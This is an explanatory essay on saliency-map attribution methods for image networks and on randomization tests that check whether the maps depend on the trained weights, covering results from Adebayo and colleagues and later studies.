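# Saliency maps that look right but ignore the model: randomization tests and the limits of human inspection

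## What is a saliency map, and what would make it a true account of a model?

A saliency map is a picture that gives each part of an input a score for its importance to a model's prediction. The input is usually a photograph and the parts are its pixels. The map is then a heat map, bright where the scores are high, that a person can compare with the photograph. An attribution method is the procedure that computes the scores from a model and an input. Developers use saliency maps to look for faults in a network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also describe a medical use, in which a network predicts a condition from a scan and the map shows the doctor which region led to the prediction, so that the doctor can allow for the network's weaknesses.

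Both uses depend on the map accurately describing the network that made the prediction. A map can trace a bird's outline sharply and still carry almost no information about the network. Much of the research since 2018 examines which methods produce such maps and whether people can recognize them by looking.

### The network behind the map

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, a long list of numbers x, and returns one score for each class it can recognise. In between lie layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights and adds constants called biases. In most image networks the results then go through ReLU units (rectified linear units), which compute max(z, 0): a positive number goes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole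 network as one nested formula:

f(x) = Wᵐ φ(Wᵐ⁻¹ φ( … φ(W¹x + b¹) … ) + bᵐ⁻¹) + bᵐ

W is the layer's weights, b is its biases, and φ is the ReLU or a similar function. The same formula describes convolutional layers, the usual kind for images, which apply a small filter of weights at every position of the image.

The model's final scores are called logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that sum to one, and the model predicts the class with the highest logit. Attribution methods usually start from the logit rather than the probability, because a class's probability can rise only because the scores of other classes fall.

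Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, a state called random initialization. Training gradually adjusts them to reduce the network's error on labelled images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) mapped the predictions of a network trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Whatever a network has learned is in its weights and biases. An untrained network with the same layers also returns scores for the same images, but those scores reflect nothing about gazelles or fire engines.

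### The main attribution methods

Write S(x) for the logit of the class that someone wants explained. The simplest method takes the gradient, the list of derivatives of S with respect to each pixel:

gradient map = ∂S/∂x

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, where the class score is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of each weight measures its pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and that function's weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation computes all of these derivatives in one pass by applying the chain rule from the output back to the input. For colour images, the researchers took absolute values and kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. A high value in the map marks a pixel where a small change would move the class score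 a lot.

That is a statement about sensitivity, and someone might want to know about contribution instead. Gradient times input serves that purpose:

gradient times input = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

The gradient map and gradient times input can rank the same features differently. Take f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with weights (0.5, 2) and input (10, 1), so that the output is 5 + 2 = 7. The gradient map is (0.5, 2), which ranks x₂ first, while gradient times input is (5, 2), which ranks x₁ first. Neither map is wrong, because a one-unit change in x₂ moves the output four times as far as the same change in x₁, but x₁ supplies five of the seven points. For this model the gradient map is the list of weights, so any change to the weights changes the map. Gradient times input can stay the same when a weight changes, because a feature with the value 0 gets a score of 0 whatever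 its weight. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background, which gradient times input can never highlight if black is encoded as 0.

The gradient has a weakness of its own, which appears when a function levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-variable network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x accounts for the entire rise. Their method, Integrated Gradients, therefore collects gradients along the straight line from a baseline input x′ (for images, usually an all-black one) to the actual input:

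IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole rise. In general, the scores of all features add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness.

For a linear model the gradient equals w at every point on the line, so Integrated Gradients gives (x − x′) ⊙ w. (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) prints half that value, which is a slip because the scores would then add up to only half the change in output.) With a baseline of (0, 0), the two-feature model gets (5, 2) again. If the analyst chooses a baseline of (8, 0) instead, it gets (1, 2), and the ranking flips even though the model, the input and the method are the same.

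SmoothGrad deals with a different complaint, which is that gradient maps of real photographs look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues found that the derivative for a single pixel can swing sharply between images that a person cannot tell apart. They proposed to average the maps of many noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad map = (1/n) Σⱼ E(x + gⱼ), with each gⱼ drawn from N(0, σ²)

E can be the gradient or another method's map. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that, judged by eye, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well and using more than 50 noisy copies changed little. On a linear model, SmoothGrad of the gradient returns w, because the gradient is the same at every input.

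Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted sharp pictures of the image features that excite a given unit, without clutter from those that inhibit it. Suppose a ReLU unit had input z on the forward pass and a signal r arrives at it on the way back. The rules are:

- plain gradient: send r onward if z > 0, otherwise 0
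- guided backpropagation: send r onward if z > 0 and r > 0, otherwise 0

Where the gradient would pass −0.5 back through an active unit, guided backpropagation passes back zero. Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is not a true gradient, and Wang and colleagues point out that it cannot show evidence against a class. Methods that send a score backwards by rules other than the plain gradient are called modified backpropagation methods. One of them, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), redistributes the prediction score from layer to layer by fixed rules, so that the scores in every layer add up to the same total.

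Guided backpropagation has trouble telling classes apart. In a photograph with a cat and a dog, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found its maps for the two animals nearly identical. Grad-CAM is meant to locate the class in question. It works at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of grids A₁, A₂ and so on, each recording how strongly one filter responds at each position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of S over each grid to get one weight per grid, then adds up the weighted grids and drops negative values:

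aₖ = average over positions of ∂S/∂Aₖ

Grad-CAM map = ReLU(Σₖ aₖAₖ)

The result is a coarse map, 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. It covers the cat when the class being explained is "cat" and the dog when it is "dog". To recover fine detail, they enlarged this map to the size of the image and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map, which produces Guided Grad-CAM.

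Two other methods, LIME and SHAP, come up often. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out the mathematics of both. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input and reports the coefficients. SHAP credits each feature with its average marginal contribution over all possible orders of adding the features, an idea from cooperative game theory.

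### Faithful and plausible

The same prediction can have many saliency maps, so we need a standard for judging them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reaches its output, and plausible if it convinces people. It can have either property without the other. They wrote about language models, but the distinction applies unchanged to images. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by humans and then produces similar ones for a model's decisions. Its explanations will be plausible, but nothing in its training ties them to what the model computes.

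They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation gives the real basis for the prediction. An explanation that looked odd might at least make the judge cautious.

An explanation can also help people work better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, because the right answers come with nicer-looking explanations, even though the highlighted words would have played no part in the decision.

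Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and won't match what the model does on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic can find a counterexample to almost any method, and they would rather measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That seems right, and it means that one bad saliency map is weak evidence against a method. The evidence is much stronger if the method's maps would look much the same for almost any network, because it is then hard to call the method even somewhat faithful.

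### The missing answer key

Anyone can check a classifier's answer by looking at the photograph to see whether it shows a gazelle, but there is usually nothing to check a saliency map against. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that humans cannot supply the right scores, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation.

The mathematics does not determine the correct scores either. Wang and colleagues observe that a map has as many unknowns as the input has features, but only one prediction to constrain them. In the two-feature example, (5, 2), (7, 0) and (3.5, 3.5) all add up to the output of 7. Extra requirements can rule out some answers, but people have to choose those requirements. Sundararajan and colleagues listed properties that any attribution should have, including completeness, and argued that these lead to Integrated Gradients. Lundstrom and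 Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give four sets of axioms that do single out the method within a certain class of methods. Even then, someone has to choose the baseline. For f(x) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly from a baseline of (0, 0) but gives all of it to x₂ from a baseline of (1, 0). In their view, asking which attribution is correct is usually ill-posed until someone has made such choices.

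Researchers have tried substitutes for a known correct map, but each has its own confound. One test measures how much of the map falls inside a box drawn around the object, but a network may properly use the surroundings, such as the leaf a butterfly sits on. Another test erases the highest-scoring pixels and checks whether the class score drops, but it may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated a faulty method from a faulty model or from the side effects of altering the image.

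Smilkov and colleagues say that, with no ground truth available, they followed earlier papers and judged maps by eye, using two criteria. A good map should highlight the object and leave the background dark. It should also distinguish between objects, so in a photograph of a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should highlight the monkey rather than the spoon.

Expecting a saliency map to leave the background dark can lead people to prefer an inaccurate map, most obviously when the model is bad. Wang and colleagues mention a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map for that classifier would highlight the snow and look like a failure, while a map that neatly outlined the wolf would look excellent and hide the fault. Smilkov and colleagues saw a similar problem in their own work, acknowledging that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient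 map might accurately describe what the network does. If so, smoothing them away would make the map look better but less accurate.

Someone looking at a saliency map is also judging display choices that have nothing to do with the network. A few pixels tend to have gradients far above the rest, and unless the software caps them (Smilkov and colleagues suggest the 99th percentile), the map can come out almost entirely black. The map also looks quite different depending on whether negative scores get a separate colour or are converted to absolute values.

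In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested visual judgement by comparing maps from trained networks with maps from randomized ones and with the output of a simple edge detector. They concluded that looking at a map is a poor way to find out whether it depends on the model. Their work leaves two questions that call for different experiments. The first is whether the map depends on the model, which a computer can test by changing the network and measuring how much the map changes. The second is whether a viewer can tell, which requires experiments on people, using maps whose relation to the model only the experimenters know.

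## How do the randomization tests work, and which methods fail them?

An edge detector is an image-processing routine that marks where brightness changes sharply. It uses no training data or neural network, so its output depends only on the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues placed edge pictures of three photographs beside saliency maps of the same photographs. The maps came from Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the edge pictures, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants.

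The researchers also multiplied a photograph by its own edge picture, which blanks out everything except the edges, and computed saliency maps for the result. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much like those for the full photograph.

A viewer can easily mistake an edge picture for an explanation. A bird's outline, for example, falls on the part of the photograph that the viewer expects the network to use, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that confirmation bias can then lead the viewer to accept the picture. But a faithful map may also look like an edge picture, because the network may rely on edges. Changing the network while keeping the photograph fixed distinguishes a faithful map from an edge picture, which will stay the same.

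### Randomizing the weights and the labels

In statistics, a randomization test compares a result from real data with the results that appear after someone deliberately scrambles the data. The parameter randomization test applies this idea to a network's weights:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace some or all of the weights with random numbers, leaving the arrangement of layers as it was.
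3. Compute the map of the same image again, with the same method.
4. Measure how alike the two maps are.

Step 2 has two versions. Cascading randomization starts with the weights of the output layer, then moves to the layer below it, and so on down to the input, while the layers already randomized stay random. Randomizing the output layer is enough to make the predictions worthless, because that layer no longer connects the network's features to the right classes. The lower layers still detect what they learned to detect, and the network loses everything it learned only when the layer nearest the input is randomized. Layer-by-layer randomization gives one layer random weights while all the others keep their trained values, which helps locate the layers a map depends on.

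In the label randomization test, the experimenter shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 may carry the label 2, and trains a new network of the same design on the shuffled set. Large networks can learn such a set by memorizing it. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until accuracy on the shuffled set exceeded 95 per cent. On new images these networks did no better than guessing, because the shuffled labels had no pattern that carried over. The experimenter then compares the new network's saliency maps of test images with those from a network trained on the true labels.

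Unlike an untrained network, a network trained on shuffled labels fits its training set closely, but its weights reflect no real relation between images and classes. The researchers illustrate the purpose of the test with CT scans. If someone assigned the diagnoses at random, retrained the network and got the same explanations, those explanations could not have been about the relation between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

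Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on photographs with a widely distributed copy of Inception v3, whose top five predictions include the right class for 93.9 per cent of ImageNet test images. The network is built from blocks that each contain filters of several sizes, so they randomized it block by block, in 17 steps. Each step replaced the filter weights, the biases and the variables of batch normalization, a rescaling operation between layers. They drew the new values from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

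The tests also used two small networks, a convolutional network with a test accuracy of 99.2 per cent and a multilayer perceptron, which has only fully connected layers, with 98.7 per cent. Both classified images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The label test covered only these small networks, so the ImageNet findings come from weight randomization alone.

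### When are two maps alike?

Step 4 needs a number, and the choice of number affects the verdict. Spearman rank correlation, the main measure in these experiments, ranks all the pixels of each map by score and compares the two rankings. Without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pixels and dᵢ is the difference between pixel i's ranks in the two maps. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

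Adebayo and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation twice, on the signed scores and on their absolute values. Suppose a five-pixel map has scores (5, 4, 3, 2, 1) before randomization and (−5, 4, 3, 2, 1) afterwards. The first pixel drops from the highest rank to the lowest and the other four each move up one place, so Σ dᵢ² = 16 + 4 = 20 and ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. With absolute values the two maps are identical and ρ = 1. The signed scores therefore have no rank correlation, even though an ordinary heat map of absolute values would look exactly the same before and after randomization.

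The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps a and b inside a small sliding window, here 5 pixels wide. In its standard form it is

SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐb + c₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂))

where μ is the average score in the window, σ² is the variance, σₐb is the covariance of the two maps, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final figure is the average over all windows. If both maps are blank in a window, every μ and σ is zero and the formula gives c₁c₂/c₁c₂ = 1. Two maps with large blank areas in the same places can therefore get a high SSIM even if their highlighted parts have little in common.

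The fourth measure uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). It divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records the directions in which values change within each cell, and correlates the results for the two maps. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and HOG only for ImageNet, because both suit natural photographs better than digits on an empty background.

To find out what a low score looks like, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. The average similarity was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, it was within 0.005. Two images of pure noise also scored close to zero on nearly every measure, and the largest value was 0.078, for HOG on uniform noise. So a high score between two saliency maps means that they have something in common, but it may only be the photograph. Noise lacks the outlines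 that any two maps of the same bird could share, so this calibration doesn't show how similar two such maps from unrelated networks would be.

### Results by method

The plain gradient passed. Randomizing the weights changed its maps, and shuffling the labels changed them substantially. Shuffling the labels also substantially changed the maps from SmoothGrad applied to the gradient.

Grad-CAM passed too, according to Adebayo and colleagues. Its maps changed with random weights and broke up into more disconnected patches with shuffled labels. The SSIM values on Inception v3 point the other way, because Grad-CAM's stayed at the top of the range throughout the cascade, along with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so blank regions may account for part of this, but whether a method passes can depend on the similarity measure used.

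Guided backpropagation failed most clearly. In every network and dataset, its maps stayed practically the same no matter how much of the network the researchers randomized. The main example is a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, with one map for each stage of the cascade. Randomizing any single layer also made almost no difference.

Guided Grad-CAM failed in the same way, although Grad-CAM alone had passed. Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, which supplies the fine detail that makes the combined maps attractive.

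Guided backpropagation did somewhat better on the label test. Its maps changed visibly when the network was trained on shuffled labels, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the image. For a handwritten 0, the map gave positive scores to most of the digit, so someone who saw only that map would have had little reason to doubt it.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are harder to classify as passing or failing. The shape of the junco was still visible in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 were random, and the maps still scored as similar to the originals on rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and HOG. But signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. As in the five-pixel example, randomization changed the signs, but the visible pattern survived because both methods multiply by the input's pixel values. On signed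 rank correlation alone, their curves for Inception v3 coincide with that of the plain gradient, which passed.

Shuffling the labels had a similar effect on these two methods. The signs of the scores changed but the shape of the input remained, most noticeably on MNIST, where the background is zero and so scores zero. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one. In their summary, they call this a mismatch between visual perception and ranking, and give neither a pass nor a fail. Users have some chance of noticing the change when positive and negative scores appear in different colours, but much less when the map shows absolute values.

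In one example, Adebayo and colleagues used several thousand hand X-rays from a Radiological Society of North America competition to train an Inception v4 network to predict a child's age in months. They drew the network's guided backpropagation map for one hand, then randomized the whole network and drew the map again. The two maps are virtually indistinguishable. This is a single image with no reported similarity score, so it adds little to the measured evidence. But it shows how convincing the failure can look, since a doctor could have received the same crisp picture of bones from a network that had learned nothing about age.

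A method that fails a test is unsuitable for some purposes but may still be useful for others. A map that stays the same when the weights change can't help find a fault in the weights, and one that stays the same when the labels change can't explain what the network learned from them. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that such a map may still carry information about the network's architecture, and they present their results as a step towards stricter evaluation of new methods, not as a verdict on existing ones. Critics have since raised objections to the tests. Even so, guided backpropagation seems unusable for debugging these particular networks.

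### Randomizing only the top of a network

Later researchers have applied the weight test to other methods and networks, but their procedures differ, so a correlation of 0.8 in one study can mean something different from 0.8 in another. The most important difference is how much of the network they randomized.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) introduced a family of attribution methods that first split a trained ReLU network f into two networks, g and h. The methods write each weight matrix W as W⁺ − W⁻, where neither part has negative entries, and use these parts to build g and h without negative weights. The predictions stay the same because f(x) = g(x) − h(x). SplitLRP applies layer-wise relevance propagation to g and h, while SplitCAM combines their activations and gradients at a chosen layer.

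They tested the methods on VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, using 566 ImageNet images. They replaced the weights of only the last three layers with Gaussian noise, so everything below those layers kept its training. The result belongs beside the early steps of the Inception v3 cascade, and it is a much gentler test than randomizing a whole network. The mean similarities were:

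| Method | HOG | Rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, four settings | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.446 to 0.562 |
| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| Gradient times input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| Gradient map | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| SplitCAM, six settings | 0.724 to 0.804 | 0.096 to 0.729 | 0.148 to 0.319 |

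SplitLRP ranked the pixels in almost exactly the same order whether or not the network's last three layers were randomized. So did deconvolution, an older method related to guided backpropagation that also drops negative values during the backward pass. Zimmermann and Loho report the SplitLRP failure and attribute it to gradients that grow enormously when no weight is negative.

As on Inception v3, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had signed rank correlations near zero and fairly high SSIM. The gradient map's 0.416 looks out of place, but the software used takes absolute values of the gradient by default. If that default was in effect, the figure measures something different from the others in its column.

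If the researchers had reported only SSIM, SplitLRP would have seemed more sensitive to the weights than Integrated Gradients. They also write that SplitCAM and a third variant, SplitGrad, show lower similarity than every established method in the comparison, particularly in rank correlation and SSIM. In their results, this holds only for SSIM. On rank correlation, gradient times input scored lower than every setting of SplitCAM and SplitGrad, and several older methods did so on HOG.

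SplitLRP also shows that a method can locate objects well and still fail the randomization test. In one setting, the brightest pixel of its map fell inside the object in 87 per cent of the test images, compared with 68 per cent for the better of two settings of standard LRP. A developer who checked only this would have preferred SplitLRP, but in the same setting its maps before and after randomization had a rank correlation of 0.999.

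A study of crop diseases carried the randomization all the way down. Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, trained MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network, to sort photographs of leaves into 38 classes of diseased and healthy plants, with a test accuracy of 99.38 per cent. Their main interest was in training a model across several farms without pooling the images, but they ran the weight test on a version trained in the ordinary way. They used 40 images, all from the four apple classes. The figures are mean rank correlations with the original map:

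| Randomized so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 0.392 | 0.746 |
| and the last feature block | 0.365 | 0.808 |
| and blocks 14 to 17 | 0.291 | 0.321 |
| and blocks 10 to 13 | 0.145 | 0.234 |
| and blocks 6 to 9 | 0.178 | 0.202 |
| and blocks 0 to 5 (whole network) | 0.177 | 0.256 |

Both kinds of map contain only non-negative scores here, so these figures correspond to rank correlations of absolute values and can't be compared with the signed correlations for VGG-16.

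Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails and that low-level image structure determines much of its map, regardless of what the classifier learned. The first conclusion seems right, because a network with a random output layer can no longer tell one disease from another, yet the SmoothGrad map hardly changes. The second is stronger than the results support. If image structure alone produced the map, the correlation should have stayed high down to the last row, but it fell from 0.81 to 0.32 when blocks 14 to 17 became random. A better reading is that these maps depend on features the network learned in its middle layers and very little on how the output layer uses those features to choose a class.

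The sample was also only forty apple leaves, photographed in similar positions against plain backgrounds, so the results are weak evidence about other plants and even weaker evidence about other kinds of image. Any two maps that separate leaf from background will correlate somewhat, which may explain part of the correlation of about 0.2 that remains at the bottom of both columns.

Even a partial failure changed how Saini and Manikandan read their other results. On 250 images of diseased leaves, the brightest pixel of the ordinary model's SmoothGrad map fell on a lesion 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 32.0 per cent for Grad-CAM and about 15.6 per cent by chance. They caution against taking SmoothGrad's higher hit rate at face value, because lesions also have strong contrast in colour and texture, so a method that responds mainly to the image would tend to find them too. The lesion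 outlines were also only rough guesses based on leaf colour.

### When the verdict depends on the network

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names the object. A saliency map can explain either the name or the position of one side of the box. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues used three detectors trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes: Faster R-CNN, SSD and the more recent EfficientDet-D0. They tested guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad versions of both on each detector, randomizing its weights in stages from the last layers backward.

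Padmanabhan and colleagues measured SSIM on 15 images. They also scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether a randomized detector's map looked like an edge picture, whether its texture had changed and whether it contained artefacts. A higher total meant more sensitivity to the weights. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 and SSD scored 5 with each of the four methods. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5 and both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1. They concluded that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the attribution method.

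They qualify that conclusion for guided backpropagation. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so guided backpropagation on this detector is the same as the plain gradient, and its score of 7 is what the earlier results for the gradient would suggest. Faster R-CNN does have ReLU units, and its guided maps contained a checkerboard pattern that persisted as the weights were randomized, which kept SSIM high. On SSD, guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad behaved like an edge detector, though it also highlighted objects other than the one in question.

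Padmanabhan and colleagues report their overall result inconsistently. In one place they say that every method passes the weight test, because the highlighted pixels, the texture and the SSIM all changed, but in their conclusion they say that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. They ran the label test only on a version of SSD trained to find debris in sonar images, so they have no label result for EfficientDet-D0. They judged that no method failed on the sonar detector, although for some objects only the intensity and texture of the map had changed. The weight test used 15 images and much of the scoring was done by eye, so the study is weak evidence about any particular pairing of method and detector, but it does give a good reason to repeat the test whenever the network changes.

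Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did well in a randomization test on a weather model. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) built a tool for inspecting forecasting models that represent the globe as a network of connected points. They explained single predictions, such as the temperature at one place, in terms of about 4.8 million input values from the two preceding states of the atmosphere. For the test, they randomized all the model's weights at once, using five different sets of random values. They ran it for predictions during Hurricane Laura in 2020, for 50 predictions chosen at random, and for the 50 predictions on which the model had made its largest errors.

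They replaced Spearman with Pearson correlation, which compares the scores directly instead of their ranks. Each prediction depends mainly on nearby points, so most of the millions of scores are almost zero. Ranking these near-zero scores would have inflated the Spearman correlation.

Lucatelli and colleagues compared the trained model's map with the randomized models' maps and, as a control, compared the randomized models' maps with one another. The randomized models' maps share the input and the architecture but nothing learned, so their similarity is a much more realistic baseline than the similarity of a saliency map to noise. For the hurricane predictions, the trained model's map was always less similar to the randomized models' maps than those maps were to one another, and the two larger groups of predictions gave consistent results. Training had therefore changed the maps by more than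 the ordinary variation between random models.

Lucatelli and colleagues contrast this result with the poor reputation of Integrated Gradients under randomization. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because they correlated signed scores, and on signed scores Integrated Gradients had also changed almost completely on Inception v3. Their maps also had almost no correlation with the input, but that doesn't quite rule out an effect like the ghostly bird shape in the earlier experiments. Multiplying an input by random positive and negative numbers also gives a map that barely correlates with the input, yet every strong input value still stands out once the signs are removed. When they added up absolute scores for each variable, such as temperature at one altitude, the resulting ranking did resemble a ranking by input size. The weather result is encouraging for users who read signed maps, but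 it does little to resolve the problem with absolute values.

All of these comparisons are between finished maps, and different computations can produce similar maps. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proposes comparing an earlier step of the calculation. It describes the backward pass as a game in which two players choose routes from the output to the input. Each attribution method corresponds to a probability distribution over routes, and adding up the routes that reach each pixel produces the map. According to the paper, the distance between two such distributions separates trained from randomized networks under cascading randomization, even where the maps look alike. If that holds up, some methods respond to the weights during the calculation but lose much of the difference in the final sum. This would matter to researchers who can inspect the routes, but it would not help a doctor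 or a developer who sees only the map.

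## Why do some maps barely depend on the weights?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) offered an early guess in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a workshop paper that preceded the full set of tests. They supposed that a saliency map depends almost entirely on the network's lower layers, which detect simple features such as edges. A convolutional network with random weights already detects many of these features, so its maps would resemble those of a trained network. In support, they cite an experiment by Alain and Bengio in which a classifier that used the features of an untrained MNIST network misclassified only 2 per cent of test images.

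Later work found that saliency methods fail for different reasons. Guided backpropagation reconstructs the input image. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the choice of class stops affecting the result a few layers below the output. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input multiply their result by the pixel values, so the image can show up in the map. Convolution can also make edges visible in a plain gradient map.

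### Guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what guided backpropagation does in a very small network. It has one convolutional layer with N filters w₁, w₂ and so on, a ReLU after each filter, and an output layer. Each filter looks at one small patch of the image at a time. If yⱼ is patch j, the logit of the class is

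S(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢⱼ max(0, wᵢ · yⱼ)

where vᵢⱼ is the output weight for filter i at patch j. Nie and colleagues assume that every weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c, and that N is large. For a single patch y, guided backpropagation then works as follows:

1. The ReLU on the forward pass selects the active filters, those with wᵢ · y > 0. Suppose the patch has two pixels with values (1, 0). The active filters are then the ones whose first weight is positive. Their second weights are negative as often as positive and average out to zero, so the average active filter points along (1, 0). Gaussian weights favour no direction, so the same holds for any patch. If inactive filters count as zero, the average is c/√(2π) times y/‖y‖, where ‖y‖ is the length of y.
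2. On the way back, each active filter gets its output weight vᵢ as a multiplier. Guided backpropagation applies a second ReLU here, the backward ReLU, which drops the negative multipliers. All the remaining ones are positive, so the weighted sum still points along y.
3. Adding the results for all patches, each in its own place, gives approximately the original image.

This result does not depend on the class. Each class has its own output weights, but they all come from the same distribution, and with enough filters only their average affects the result.

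The plain gradient has no backward ReLU, so about half of the active filters get a negative multiplier. The positive and negative copies of the patch cancel, leaving noise. DeconvNet, the deconvolution method that did badly on VGG-16, has the backward ReLU but ignores which filters were active. It therefore averages over filters on both sides of the patch, and in this small network it also produces noise.

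Max-pooling changes the outcome for DeconvNet. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and on the backward pass the signal returns only to the unit that supplied that value. That unit was usually active, so max-pooling roughly limits the signal to active units, a step that DeconvNet itself omits. The substitute is imperfect, which may explain the odd texture in DeconvNet's maps.

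The small patches matter because averaging works only if there are many filters for each number to be recovered. A 3 by 3 colour patch contains 27 numbers, and Nie and colleagues estimate that at most on the order of 1,000 filters would keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected unit sees the whole image, and a 224 by 224 pixel colour image contains 150,528 numbers. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters gave a recognizable guided backpropagation map of a tabby cat, while a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units gave noise. Even when they shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels for the fully connected network and used 70,000 hidden units, the picture was worse than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

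The last step of the proof treats the result as an exact copy of the photograph, which is true only if all patches have the same norm. The formula returns y/‖y‖, so faint patches appear as strongly as vivid ones. This hardly weakens the conclusion, because the picture with its contrast evened out still comes from the photograph and not from the class.

Nie and colleagues argue less formally about trained weights than about random ones. Trained filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so a patch of plain sky activates few of them and disappears from the map. Higher layers remove more patches. What remains is a partial copy of the image, often the outline of the main object with much of the background gone, which is what people hope to see in a saliency map. To check this, they gave VGG-16 its trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights above it. Each additional trained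 convolutional layer removed more of the background, while training the dense layers at the top made almost no difference.

Nie and colleagues also try to explain why a trained network's maps look alike for all classes. Two units in the first dense layer of VGG-16 have almost the same histogram of weights, and they infer that backpropagating from either gives almost the same picture. This inference is loose, since two units can have the same spread of weights attached to quite different inputs. Their direct measurements are more convincing. On 10,000 ImageNet images, they compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The distance between the maps was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both a trained and a random VGG-16. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it a busby, a kind of fur hat. The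 gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

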